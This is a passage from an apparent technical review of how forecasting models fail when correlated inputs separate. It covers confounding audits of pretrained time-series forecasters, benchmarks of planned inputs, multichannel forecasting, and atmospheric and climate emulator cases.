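For this simple forecaster, the error is still modest at an average correlation of 0.91 and climbs steeply above that. The ordinary regression in the experiment probably began to fail at a lower correlation because it had more to estimate. Its 252 candidate terms were the 21 inputs, their squares and the 210 products of two different inputs.

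No single correlation threshold suits every sample size. For two inputs that become independent when the forecaster is in use, the excess error is proportional to 1/(*n*(1 − ρ²)), where *n* is the number of training observations and ρ is the correlation between the inputs in training. A correlation of 0.976 with 4,000 observations therefore produces as much excess error as a correlation of 0.9 with 1,000.

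The rule can also be too lenient when a cause is missing from the recorded inputs. An input with no effect of its own might have a correlation of 0.7 with a missing cause of variance 1. The excess error is 1.0 without this input. With it, the excess error is 0.51 while the correlation lasts and 1.49 if the correlation disappears. A table of correlations between the recorded inputs cannot reveal this problem, because the missing cause is not in the table.

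### Neural processes with extra knowledge

A *neural process* is a neural network trained on many small prediction tasks so that it can fit a new one from a few observations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained two versions on tasks that were each a curve, *y* = *ax* + sin(*bx*) plus noise. One was an ordinary neural process, and the other was also given the exact value of either *a* or *b* for each task. Across the training tasks, *a* had a variance of 1 and *b* a variance of 2, with a covariance between 0 and 1.4 (a correlation between 0 and 0.99). In the test tasks, *a* and *b* were independent.

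The two correlated quantities here are parameters that define a whole curve, whereas most forecasters use inputs measured at each point, such as temperature and daylight. The experiment is therefore only indirectly relevant to them, but it resembles the case where a cause is missing from the inputs. A model given *a* but not *b* can use *a* as a proxy for *b*, which helps only while the two correlate.

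Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report log-likelihoods instead of squared errors, so higher scores are better. The table compares the two versions when they are given no points from the new curve and when they are given ten.

| Training correlation | No points, with knowledge | No points, without | Ten points, with knowledge | Ten points, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −139.1 | −209.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
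| 0.21 | −174.4 | −196.5 | −0.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.42 | −266.1 | −221.7 | 0.2 | −4.5 |
| 0.64 | −356.4 | −214.0 | −6.2 | −18.2 |
| 0.85 | −795.6 | −321.8 | −81.2 | −70.6 |
| 0.99 | −1367.3 | −410.7 | −342.7 | −324.9 |

When the network was given no data points, accurate knowledge of one parameter made its forecasts worse once the training correlation reached 0.42, probably because the network had learned to infer the unknown parameter from the known one. At a training correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation of *b* for a given *a* is only 0.2. In the test tasks it is 1.4 for every value of *a*, so the network confidently predicts the wrong curve.

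With ten points, the knowledge matters much less. The version without it still falls from 1.8 to −324.9, nearly as far as the version with it. Both had trained almost entirely on curves in which *a* and *b* rose together, and they could not adapt to other combinations even when given part of the curve. Increasing the number of points to fifteen barely helped, although a regression using the formula could probably estimate both parameters well from that many.

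The scores show a clear trend but cannot be converted into squared errors, because a drop in log-likelihood may reflect worse forecasts, overconfidence or both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained only one network of each version at each correlation, so their standard errors reflect variation between test tasks but not between training runs.

### A test in the opposite direction

Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, mainly studied prediction beyond the range of the training data. They trained forecasters on 1,000 observations of two independent, heavy-tailed inputs, then raised the correlation between the inputs to 0.8 in a test set of 200. The target was the sum of a square-root effect of one input, a cubic effect of the other and noise with a standard deviation of 2.

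An ordinary random forest had the highest root mean squared error of the four methods compared. A local linear forest, which fits a sloping line near each prediction instead of a constant, had a lower error, and engression, which models the whole distribution of the target, had a lower error still. Progression, the paper's own method, had the lowest. It transforms the inputs and target so that their relationship becomes roughly linear at the extremes. The comparison gave progression an advantage because the true rule was a sum of separate effects, as progression assumes.

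This test is weak evidence about the failure that most concerns people who build forecasters. With independent training inputs, a forecaster can learn each effect separately, and a linear forecaster then has the same excess error at every test correlation. The main difficulty here was probably predicting at extreme values, where a random forest can only repeat its predictions from the edge of the training data. Buriticá and Engelke also tested only one strength of correlation, so their results do not show where errors begin to rise.

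### Where the error starts to climb

In the experiment by Dormann and colleagues, the level of correlation at which error began to rise depended on the method. Ordinary regression began to worsen at a condition number of about 10 (an average within-group correlation of 0.78 to 0.91), and principal component regression did no better. Several other latent-variable methods worked up to about 30 (0.97 to 0.995). With independent test inputs, the lasso, generalised additive models and tree methods worked up to 150 to 200 (above 0.998). The tree methods started with higher error, so a flatter error curve did not always mean better forecasts.

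With ten observed points, the neural processes began to fail at a training correlation somewhere between 0.64 and 0.85. Most of the regression methods began to fail at higher correlations, but this does not show that neural networks are more fragile, because the tests differ in their scores, sample sizes and the roles of the correlated quantities.

In both experiments, a change in correlation could worsen performance far more than a poor choice of method did while the correlation held. With ten data points, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's two versions never differed by more than 18 in log-likelihood at the same training correlation, but raising that correlation from 0.64 to 0.99 lowered each version's log-likelihood by more than 300. The choice of method matters most once the correlation no longer holds, when methods that performed almost equally well on in-distribution data can have very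 different errors.

None of these experiments involved a large model. Each simulation by Dormann and colleagues had 1,000 observations, and the neural processes were small networks trained on curves from a single formula. A large forecaster trained on thousands of different series may have had many training examples in which two inputs move separately, which none of these models had. It may also have learned to treat inputs that move together as interchangeable, since that works well in most series.

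## Testing pretrained forecasters on planned inputs

A *pretrained forecaster*, also called a time series foundation model, is a large model trained on many different series. It can forecast a new series from that series' history without further training. Several recent models also accept other inputs, including future values. For example, a retailer can enter the price it plans to charge on each of the next 30 days, or a doctor can enter a schedule of doses. They can then change the plan and run the forecast again. Users would naturally treat the difference between the two forecasts as the effect of the change.

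Choosing a plan freely is an intervention, so it can break correlations in the historical data. For example, if a retailer has usually raised prices when demand was strong, a forecaster may predict that raising prices in an ordinary week will increase sales.

*SSMCGM-Stream* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a glucose forecaster for people with diabetes. Given planned insulin doses, the forecaster first predicted a rise in glucose, even though insulin lowers it, and then a fall that was greater at higher doses. *SSMCGM-Stream* warns against reading this response as causal, because correction doses taken on their own made up only about a third of cases. Many of the other doses presumably came with meals, which raise glucose.

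### An audit that varies the history

Real records contain the outcome of only one plan, so they rarely reveal whether a predicted effect is right. In a single-author preprint from October 2026, Bai avoided this problem by simulating the data. The simulation has a common cause *Z*, a control *X* that the planner can set, and a target *Y*. For example, *Z* could be seasonal demand, *X* a shop's spending on advertising and *Y* its sales. At each time step,

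*Z*ₜ = 0.6*Z*ₜ₋₁ + noise

*X*ₜ = 0.5*X*ₜ₋₁ + *αZ*ₜ₋₁ + noise

*Y*ₜ = 0.5*Y*ₜ₋₁ + *βX*ₜ + *γZ*ₜ₋₁ + noise

Every noise term has variance 1. The common cause influences the control with link strength *α* and directly influences the target with confounding strength *γ*. The planner needs *β*, the effect of the control, which is 1 in the main experiment.

Bai generated histories of 512 steps, some in which *Z* influenced *X* and some, the randomised histories, in which *α* was zero. Each forecaster then predicted the next 64 steps twice, the second time with every future value of *X* raised by one standard deviation. The forecaster's estimate of *β* is the difference between the two forecasts at the first step, divided by the size of the increase.

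The correct estimate is the same for both kinds of history. The *confounding gap* is the average estimate from linked histories minus the average from randomised ones, so measuring it doesn't require knowing *β*. A forecaster that never responds to *X* has a gap of zero, so Bai also checks whether the estimate from randomised histories is close to *β*.

The tests also vary in whether the forecaster receives no values of *Z*, only past values, or both past and future values. In the last case the forecaster has all the information it needs, because raising *X* does not change *Z*.

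### One case worked through

Let *α* and *γ* both be 1, and suppose a least-squares forecaster receives the past values of *Z* but not the future ones.

1. The forecaster regresses *Y* on its own previous value, on *X* and on the previous *Z*. With a long history it recovers the true weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.
2. To forecast, it also needs future values of *Z*, so it estimates them from the planned *X*. The slope for this estimate is the covariance of *Z*ₜ₋₁ and *X*ₜ divided by the variance of *X*, which is 2.23/5.20, or about 0.43.
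3. Raising the planned *X* by 1 therefore raises the forecast by 1 directly and by another 0.43 through the estimate of *Z*. The estimated effect is 1.43, although the true effect is 1.
4. When the link is cut, *X* carries no information about *Z* and the estimated effect is 1. The confounding gap is 0.43.

The second step goes wrong because the planner raises *X* by choice, which leaves *Z* unchanged. The step would be sensible if the forecaster were predicting *Y* after someone had observed a high *X*, since *X* would then be a proxy for *Z*. Bai proves more generally that even the best possible forecaster for observational data gives the true effect plus a confounding term, unless its inputs account for every common cause.

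If *Z* is hidden altogether, the same equations give estimates of about 1.51 with the link and 0.88 without it. The second estimate is below 1 because yesterday's *Y* partly stands in for *Z*. Among days with the same previous *Y*, a high *X* suggests that the control, not *Z*, had kept *Y* high.

### A stronger correlation can mean a smaller bias

It would be easy to assume that the bias grows with the correlation between *X* and *Z*. With *γ* fixed at 1 and only the past of *Z* available, the equations give:

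| Link strength *α* | Correlation of *X* and *Z* | Standard deviation of *X* | Bias per unit of *X* | Bias per standard deviation of *X* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.26 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.52 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 2.28 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 0.85 | 3.17 | 0.33 | 1.06 |

The bias per unit equals *γ* times the correlation times the standard deviation of *Z* divided by that of *X*. It peaks at a correlation of about 0.64 and then falls, because a stronger link raises the correlation but also makes *X* vary more, so each unit of *X* corresponds to a smaller change in *Z*.

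The absolute error keeps growing for a planner who changes *X* by one standard deviation, as in Bai's queries. The grid does not hold the variance of *X* fixed, so it does not isolate the effect of correlation. This does not affect the audit's main comparison, because Bai compares each forecaster with least squares at the same settings.

### Results for four pretrained forecasters

Bai tested Amazon's Chronos-2, Google's TimesFM-2.5, TiRex-2 (built on a recurrent network), and TabPFN-TS (which treats forecasting as prediction from a table). TimesFM-2.5 forecasts from the target's history alone, but an add-on called XReg handles other inputs by linear regression. Without XReg, its forecasts did not respond to *X*, so its gap was zero.

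Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 ran on the full grid of five values each of *α* and *γ*, with 600 simulated histories per combination. The other two models ran on nine combinations. For each model, Bai fitted a line relating the measured gaps to those the theory predicts for least squares. A slope of 1 means the model's estimates are as confounded as those of least squares, and a slope of 0 means they are not confounded.

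In a separate experiment, Bai set *β* to zero, so that *X* had no effect on *Y*. The last two columns give the average effect each model still predicted after linked histories.

| Forecaster | Slope, *Z* hidden | Slope, past *Z* only | Gap remaining when future *Z* is supplied | False effect, past *Z* only | False effect, future *Z* supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
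| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 1.78 | 58% | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 1.56 | 107% | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | – | 89% | – | 0.44 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with XReg | 1.26 | 1.62 | 88% | 0.72 | 0.31 |

TabPFN-TS discards any input without future values, so it treats a past-only *Z* the same as a hidden one, and its remaining gap is measured relative to the hidden case. With randomised histories, the false effects were within 0.01 of zero for every model. The false effects therefore come from the correlation in the history, not from a tendency to attribute an effect to *X* whatever the history.

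A slope of 1 is expected when *Z* is hidden, because the history doesn't contain the information needed to do better. To explain the slopes above 1, Bai proposes that most of the models respond as if they had regressed *Y* on *X* alone, without separating today's effect from the part of *Y* that carries over from yesterday. In the worked case with *Z* hidden, such a regression estimates the effect at 2.32 with the link and 1.33 without it, a gap of 0.99 instead of 0.63. When Bai used this regression as the reference, the slopes for Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-2.5 were between 0.94 and 1.17.

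This explanation fits the gaps better than it fits the estimates themselves. The simpler regression should give about 1.33 after randomised histories, and TimesFM-2.5 with XReg, which uses that regression, gave 1.32. But with *Z* hidden, Chronos-2 gave 0.84 and TiRex-2 gave 0.95, so they must be doing something else as well.

The slopes also describe only the first forecast step. Bai had planned to score the whole forecast, but switched to the first step before running the grid because the least-squares check did not match the theory when scored that way. Over later steps with past *Z* only, the average gap rises from 0.33 to 0.65 for least squares, and from 0.6–0.8 to 0.85–0.9 for Chronos-2 and TiRex-2. The two models are still more confounded than least squares, but by a smaller margin. Bai had fixed the result categories in advance, and none allowed a slope above 1.4, so cases with higher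 slopes are officially "unclassified".

Supplying past values of *Z* barely changed the average gap, which was 0.77 with *Z* hidden and 0.73 with its past supplied for Chronos-2, and 0.62 in both cases for TiRex-2. Supplying future values of *Z* helped Chronos-2 somewhat but caused a different error in TiRex-2, whose estimate from randomised histories fell from 0.97 to 0.63, and to 0.09 when *γ* was 1.5. With such a strong second input, TiRex-2 almost stopped responding to the control, even when there was no correlation to correct for. A user who supplies the common cause, as textbooks on causal inference recommend, could therefore get a less accurate estimate of the control's effect from this model.

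### Missing information or unused information

A model may give a confounded estimate because it lacks the information it needs or because it fails to use it. To separate the two cases, Bai built pairs of simulations that share the same variances and covariance of *X* and *Y* but differ in the effect of *X* on *Y*. In one pair, the first simulation has an effect of 1 and a confounding strength of 1, and the second has no effect and a confounding strength of 3. A regression of *Y* on *X* gives a slope of 1.5 in both.

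No forecaster can tell such a pair apart when *Z* is hidden, and none of those tested did. When Bai supplied *Z*, including its future values, least squares recovered all of the difference between the two effects, Chronos-2 recovered 75 per cent and TiRex-2 recovered 34 per cent. This is the clearest evidence in the audit that the pretrained models fail to use some useful information, because the inputs they received were enough to determine the correct answer.

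Longer histories did not remove the confounding either. This is expected when *Z* is hidden, because a cause is missing, but it also happened when the future of *Z* was supplied. After 2,048 steps, Chronos-2 still had an average gap of 0.39 with *Z* supplied, compared with 0.98 with *Z* hidden. Longer histories did correct the model's weak response to *X*. With randomised histories and *Z* supplied, the size of its response rose from 77 per cent of the true effect after 128 steps to 99 per cent after 2,048.

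Bai also looked for the missing information inside the models with *linear probes*, simple regressions trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal values. Probes on Chronos-2 distinguished linked from randomised histories with 96 per cent accuracy and explained 71 to 80 per cent of the variation in the true effect. For TiRex-2, the figures were 94 per cent and 86 to 90 per cent. Bai concludes that the models represent the right answer but do not use it.

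The probes do not fully support that conclusion. Bai trained them on 600 simulated histories with known effects, so the probes themselves may partly compute the effect. Ordinary regression statistics calculated from the raw histories did even better, at over 99 per cent on both tasks, so a network could do well here simply by preserving its input. The probes on Chronos-2 also failed to recover the size of the bias, which a model would need in order to correct its estimate.

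The results also held in a simulation with curved relationships. With *Z* hidden, the average gaps were 0.57 for Chronos-2, 0.47 for TiRex-2 and 0.30 for a flexible regression. Supplying future values of *Z* helped Chronos-2 more than it did in the linear simulation, leaving 16 per cent of the gap it had with past values.

Bai also ran both models on DoTime, a public benchmark of simulated interventions with 12,150 test cases. The models forecast the level of the target better than any other method without access to the true answers, but they predicted the direction of the intervention's effect correctly in only 67 to 68 per cent of cases. A regression that did not correct for common causes was right in 77 per cent. Confounding probably does not explain this shortfall. In the cases with an observed common cause, correcting for it raised the regression's score only from 79 to 81 per cent,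 while Chronos-2 scored 68.

### Physical test rigs

The audit's last experiments used recordings from two laboratory rigs, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel. In the wind tunnel, the control was the load on the intake fan, the possible common cause was the load on the exhaust fan, and the target was air pressure. In the light tunnel, the control was the current to a red lamp, the second input was a green lamp, and the target was a colour sensor. The operators set these inputs by random walks, so the true effects can be estimated well over the whole recording. Within a window of 576 steps, however, two slow random walks often correlate by chance, so the amount of confounding varies between windows.

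When least squares was given only the past of the second input, its error in the wind tunnel changed one for one with the confounding in each window, as predicted. The responses of Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 barely depended on the confounding, but they were too small, at 0.2 to 0.5 times the true effect in the wind tunnel. In the light tunnel, Chronos-2's responses were 0.6 to 0.8 times the true effect, and Bai reports no other unmodified model there.

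A weak response can help when the correlation in a window is misleading. The true effect in the wind tunnel was 16.4, so a forecaster that always predicted no effect would have a root mean squared error of 16.4.

| Forecaster | Second input hidden | Past values only | Future values supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 21.2 | 34.8 | 7.9 |
| Chronos-2 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 10.5 |
| TiRex-2 | 15.9 | 15.2 | 14.1 |

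TiRex-2 was hardly better than predicting no effect. Both pretrained models still beat least squares, except when least squares had the future values of the second input. Someone planning fan speeds from these forecasts would underestimate every change, but would avoid the large errors that a regression on a short window can make.

It is unclear why the same models over-respond in the simulations and under-respond on the rigs. They may tend to forecast that slow series will stay near their recent values. In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) changed the process that generated simulated series and found signs that Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 overestimate persistence. They tested a small set of generators and describe this bias only as a possibility.

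Measuring the confounding gap also requires data in which the confounding varies. Bai tried the procedure on public data from an electricity transformer and found almost no such variation between windows, so the gap was close to zero for every model. On the same data, least squares and Chronos-2 gave estimates of the effect with opposite signs, and only an experiment could have shown which was correct.

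### Weak responses without confounding

In *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, Won (2026) tested forecasters on engineering systems driven by an outside input, such as a weight on a spring pushed by a varying force. Won gave each forecaster 1,024 past samples, changed the next 128 input values in six ways, such as halving or removing the input, and compared the predicted change in the output with the true change. An error of 0 is perfect, and predicting no change gives an error of 1.

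TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS had errors between 0.98 and 1.02 on all six types of simulated system. By default, TimesFM-2.5's add-on relates the output only to the input at the same moment, and TabPFN-TS behaves similarly. A weight on a spring responds with a delay, so its output is almost unrelated to the input at the same moment. In Bai's simulation, *X* acts on *Y* in the same step, which may be why the same two models responded there.

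Adding 32 delayed copies of the original input restored the size of TimesFM-2.5's response to 0.81 to 1.08 times the true effect, but its error was still 0.40 to 0.87. Won attributes this error to regression on many correlated columns, where least squares cannot reliably divide an effect between them. If the force has only ever followed a single sine wave, every delayed copy is an exact combination of two others, and there is no way to separate their effects from the history alone. After such a history, Chronos-2 had an error of 0.95, and a standard regression on past inputs and outputs had an error of 0.84.

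Chronos-2 was the only one of the three that used the input's history by default. Its predicted changes had the right direction but only 0.33 to 0.80 of the right size. For the weight on a spring, its error fell from 0.94 to 0.57 as the history grew from 128 to 8,192 samples, while the standard regression had an error of 0.02 with 256 samples. Surprisingly, Chronos-2's error also fell, from 0.73 to 0.37, as noise in the recorded output rose from zero to 30 per cent of the output's standard deviation, which suggests that clean simulated data differ from the series in its training.

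The input histories in Won's simulations were random, so they contain no confounding. The weak responses agree with Bai's estimates from randomised histories, which for Chronos-2 were also below the true effect. A forecaster can have both a weak response and a confounding gap. If the true effect is 1, a forecaster that gives 0.8 after randomised histories and has a confounding gap of 0.2 will give exactly 1 after linked histories, so an effect size that looks correct may result from two errors that cancel. In each audit, further training on a few thousand simulated series reduced the fault being tested.

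The two audits differ on whether forecast accuracy is a useful guide to how well a model predicts an input's effect. Across Won's models and systems, forecast error and error in the predicted effect had a rank correlation of 0.92. In those systems an unforeseen input drives most of the output, so a model can hardly forecast well without predicting the response correctly. Where a target also depends on its own past or on other causes, a model can forecast accurately and still get the response wrong. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) compared glucose forecasts under pairs of insulin plans with the same history and future meals, and found that the most accurate forecaster need not be the best on other measures that matter for treatment.

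### Benchmarks that test new values instead of new combinations

Two larger benchmarks also test pretrained forecasters on planned inputs, but neither mainly measures correlation shift. *CovNovBench* (Pan, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasters when a planned input takes values that the series has never had. It compares the future values of each input separately with that input's history. If past doses were 1 and 3, a dose of 2 is familiar and a dose of 4 is new. A new combination of familiar values, such as mild weather in a dark January, therefore counts as in-distribution.

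Pan and colleagues tested six models on 88,476 series covering simulated tumours, river flow and intensive care. Error was higher with new values in 52 of 54 comparisons within the same model and data set. Chronos-2's scaled error on river flow was 1.06 with familiar upstream flows, 1.90 with moderately unusual ones and 5.41 with extreme ones. These results are strong evidence that unfamiliar values make these forecasters less accurate.

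The largest increases in error are harder to interpret. When a simulated tumour patient started treatment for the first time, errors were 24 to 57 times those for patients who continued a treatment. But the score divides each error by the typical step-to-step change in the patient's history, and an untreated tumour probably grows smoothly, which would make the divisor small and the score large. Some of the data are also confounded, because doctors give drugs to patients who are getting worse, and rain raises the flow both upstream and downstream. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and do not present the results as estimates of causal effects.

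WhatIf-Bench, by Ashok and colleagues, tests forecasters on 37,665 tasks built from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each task gives the forecaster a history of events in which one to five inputs changed for a while and the target responded. The future inputs either repeat the values of a past event ("Replay") or go beyond their past range ("Novel"). Skill, the percentage reduction in error compared with repeating the last observed value, ranged from 48 to 85 per cent on Replay futures and from −7 to 50 per cent on Novel ones. General-purpose language models scored highest on both, and linear regression scored lowest on Novel futures.

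The number of inputs made little difference on Replay futures. On Novel futures, the skill of the language model Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75 per cent with one input to 19 per cent with five, and that of linear regression fell from 12 to −50 per cent. Ashok and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of extending a joint effect to new values. The way they generated the events may contribute, because all the changed inputs within each past event push the target in the same direction. A short history therefore contains little evidence about how much of the effect belongs to each input. Dividing the effect wrongly does no harm when an old combination recurs, but it matters when each input moves further by a different amount. Skill on Novel futures also rose with the number of past events, from 6 to 35 per cent for Chronos-2, which is consistent with this explanation. A simpler explanation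 for the decline is that five inputs together move the target further outside its past range than one does.

In a Novel future, the inputs again all push the target in the same direction, so the benchmark largely preserves the dependence between them. The benchmark could test a correlation shift if the future event kept every input within its past range but had some push the target up and others push it down. The formulas that generate the data already give the correct response for such combinations. However, Ashok and colleagues would have to relax their rule of discarding any task with an event that moves the target by less than 10 per cent, because opposing effects often cancel.

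## Cases from multichannel, atmospheric and hydrological forecasting

Forecasters built for practical use have also failed when their inputs stopped moving together. It is harder to show that the correlation caused these failures than it is in a purpose-built simulation, because a real shift usually changes many things at once. The best evidence comes from retraining the same forecaster on data in which the inputs vary separately and seeing whether the failure disappears. Researchers have done this for a climate emulator, but the evidence from other fields is less direct.

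### Many series at once

Multichannel forecasting means predicting several series, or *channels*, that are recorded together, such as the electricity use of 321 customers. A *channel-dependent* forecaster predicts each channel from the recent history of all of them, while a *channel-independent* forecaster applies the same rule to every channel, using only that channel's own history. Channel-independent forecasters cannot depend on correlations between channels, so comparing the two kinds seems like a natural test of whether those correlations do harm.

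In *The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off*, Han, Ye and Zhan (2023) compared channel-independent versions of seven methods, which forecast each channel from its own past alone, with versions that use all the channels. The methods ranged from linear regression to Transformer neural networks, and the nine public data sets covered electrical equipment, electricity use, road traffic, exchange rates, weather and influenza. In 95 of 120 comparisons, the mean squared error of the channel-independent version was more than 10 per cent lower, and in 9 it was more than 10 per cent higher. The average reduction ranged from 26 per cent for linear regression to 40 per cent for a Transformer called Informer. Ignoring the other channels cut the error of linear regression from 1.52 to 0.32 on one of the equipment data sets, but raised it by about a fifth on the weather data.

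Han and colleagues attribute these results to drift in *autocorrelation*, the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. They show that the weights of a channel-independent linear forecaster depend only on the average autocorrelation across channels, while those of a channel-dependent one depend on every channel's autocorrelation and on the correlations between channels. In seven of the nine data sets, the average autocorrelation changed less between the training and test periods than the autocorrelation of most individual channels did.

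This is weak evidence that correlations between channels caused the errors. Han and colleagues measured drift within each channel, and such drift usually means that the relationship between past and future values has changed too. Averaging also makes drift look smaller in almost any data, because the squared change in an average cannot exceed the average of the squared changes.

A shortage of data could also explain much of the difference. With seven channels, a channel-dependent linear forecaster has 49 times as many weights as a channel-independent one. With 321 customers and 96 past values for each, it has 30,816 inputs, more than the 26,304 hours in the data set, so it would probably do badly even if the data did not drift. Han and colleagues also tested a channel-dependent method with a penalty on its weights, and it beat both original versions in most cases. The other channels therefore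 seem to contain useful information that the unpenalised forecasters did not exploit.

*Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (Deng, Pechenizkiy and Deng, 2026) shows that the correlations between weather channels change over time, but that combining channels can still improve forecasts. The method leaves a trained forecaster unchanged and adds a small network that corrects its forecasts, learning from each outcome once it is known. Across seven forecasters, six data sets and four forecast lengths, sharing corrections between channels lowered the mean squared error by 10.6 per cent compared with a leading method that corrects each channel separately. Adding the same number of parameters without sharing gained only about 1 per cent. Errors often occur in several channels at once, and a channel-independent forecaster cannot use that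 pattern. These gains depend on a steady supply of new outcomes, so they do not show that a channel-dependent forecaster would cope with the same shifts without adaptation.

The channels that correlate with a target also change with the forecast length. Choi, Park and Cho (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting*, studied 307 traffic sensors, among other data. The ten sensors most correlated with a given sensor's value one step ahead had almost no overlap with the ten most correlated with its value 48 steps ahead. Choosing channels separately for each forecast length improved ridge regression in 21 of 32 cases, by 5 per cent on average, although the median gain was 1 per cent. The same kind of selection, applied to iTransformer, a neural network that combines channels, produced an average gain of 0.2 per cent.

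They then replaced the histories of all the other channels with histories from a different time. This preserves the pattern within each channel but breaks its correlation with the target's history, so it resembles a test at a correlation of 0. iTransformer's mean squared error rose in all eight tests, by 16 per cent on average. This increase shows that the network uses the other channels, but not that it uses them wrongly, because the replacement also removes genuine information.

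Choi and colleagues repeated the replacement one channel at a time for three networks. The rankings of the most important channels hardly agreed across networks, with rank correlations between −0.09 and 0.10. A builder therefore cannot tell from the data alone which correlation's loss would most harm a particular network's forecasts.

### A network that mistook an effect of rain for a cause

Global atmospheric models divide the atmosphere into boxes typically 25 to 200 km wide, which are too wide to represent individual storm clouds. A *parametrization* is a rule that estimates the combined effect of such small-scale processes on the average conditions in each box. Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019), in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, trained a neural network to make this estimate.

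Brenowitz and Bretherton trained a network on 80 days of a detailed simulation of an ocean-covered planet, averaging its 4 km grid into 160 km boxes. The network received the temperature and humidity at every height in a box, the sea-surface temperature and the incoming sunlight. It predicted how much small-scale processes would heat and moisten the air at each height. They then coupled the network to a coarse model that calculates the winds. Every two minutes, the network's output changed the temperature and humidity it received at the next step. Within days, the coupled simulation produced extreme storms one box wide and crashed.

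To find the cause, they calculated how the network's output responds to a small change in each input. An extra gram of water per kilogram of air at a height of about 12 km made the network predict that all the air below would dry by more than 10 grams per kilogram per day. This is physically implausible, because storm clouds begin in the lower atmosphere and grow upwards.

Upper-air humidity is mostly an effect of storms. Rising air carries water up, and the water remains there for only about three hours, so in the training data moist air at that height was an excellent proxy for current rain. In the coupled simulation, a small excess of moisture at that height led the network to predict more rain and more heating. The heating made the air rise faster, which carried up more moisture and led the network to predict still more rain. Coupling thus changed what determined the input, as an operator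 does by setting a price.

Brenowitz and Bretherton retrained the network without humidity inputs above about 6.5 km or temperature inputs above about 11 km. The coupled simulation then ran for up to 100 days without crashing. Over the first ten days, its errors in temperature and humidity were about half those of a coarse simulation without any parametrization, which is a weak baseline. The simulation still drifted, with both tropical rainfall and the large-scale circulation that carries moisture towards the equator weakening.

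The implausible response and the success of the remedy are fairly strong evidence that the network depended on an effect of rain. But the removed inputs came from heights where the network predicted poorly, and Brenowitz and Bretherton also set its initial predictions at those heights to zero. The new network was much less sensitive overall, which may have helped keep the simulation stable whatever had caused the original fault.

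A follow-up study makes the role of humidity less clear. Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, combined the original network's responses with simple equations for waves in the atmosphere. They expected a simulation to crash if waves faster than about 5 metres per second grew. They then zeroed the network's responses to upper-air humidity, temperature or both.

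| Upper-air responses removed | Speed of the fastest growing wave | Full coupled simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 m/s | Crashed |
| Temperature | 50 m/s | Not reported |
| Humidity | 100 m/s | Not reported |
| Both | 1 m/s | Stable |

Removing humidity alone did not help in this analysis, although the earlier study had attributed the problem mainly to that input. Removing it may have failed to help because Brenowitz and colleagues did not retrain the network after each removal. If two correlated inputs have large weights that partly cancel, the error from one is no longer offset when the other is removed. A network trained from the start without upper-air humidity might therefore behave differently.

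The same remedy failed on networks trained with data from another climate model, which runs a small cloud simulation inside each grid box. One of these networks crashed every coupled simulation within about two weeks, and removing the upper-air inputs did not stop the crashes. Brenowitz and colleagues suspect that the network simply fitted its training data imperfectly, because they had tuned it less than a similar network that ran for years.

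The misleading correlation may also have been weaker in the second data set, so that removing the upper-air inputs would have corrected less. That data set separates the conditions before each burst of cloud activity from the response that follows, at 30-minute intervals. In the first data set, conditions were recorded every three hours, by which time the upper-air humidity already reflected the rain. A crash in a coupled simulation is not in itself evidence of a spurious correlation.

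### Carbon dioxide and warm seas

The clearest case comes from the Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), a neural network that reproduces a physics-based climate model at about a hundred times its speed. It predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours at a time from inputs that include sea-surface temperature and carbon dioxide concentration. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) studied why earlier versions failed when one of these two inputs changed without the other.

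One earlier version was trained on simulations of 1940 to 2020, when the seas warmed as carbon dioxide rose. The other was trained on climates that had settled at one, two or four times a recent concentration of carbon dioxide, so its seas were warmer in the climates with more carbon dioxide. Both were accurate as long as the two inputs, sea temperature and carbon dioxide, kept this relationship. The second, for example, could reproduce a settled climate at three times the recent concentration, which was not in its training data.

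The network made large errors when the two inputs were varied independently. Clark and colleagues ran the first version with the observed sea temperatures from 1980 to 2020 but with carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level. The air near the surface warmed by only about 0.3 °C, much less than in the physics-based model, because the network attributed too much of the warming to carbon dioxide. When they warmed the seas by 4 °C and left carbon dioxide at historical levels, the network predicted that the land would cool. This could happen if the network gave sea temperature a weight of the wrong sign and compensated with too much weight on carbon dioxide, as least squares can when two inputs are strongly correlated.

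The second version failed when carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled. In the physics-based model, the upper atmosphere cools within about two months, but the lower atmosphere warms slowly because the ocean takes years to heat up. The emulator moved almost at once towards the climate expected with quadrupled carbon dioxide, even though the sea was still cool. Its rainfall also dropped by nearly 1 mm a day, about ten times as much as it should have. Most of that drop came from a built-in correction that keeps atmospheric water consistent. The network had added water vapour too quickly, and the correction reduced rainfall to compensate.

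Clark and colleagues then used the physics-based model to run nine five-year simulations in which the seas warmed by 1 °C a year while the carbon dioxide concentration changed at random every 30 days. They trained some new emulators on 90 years of data that included data from these simulations, and others on 90 years of data that did not. Both groups used the same network design, and they trained each configuration from two random starting points.

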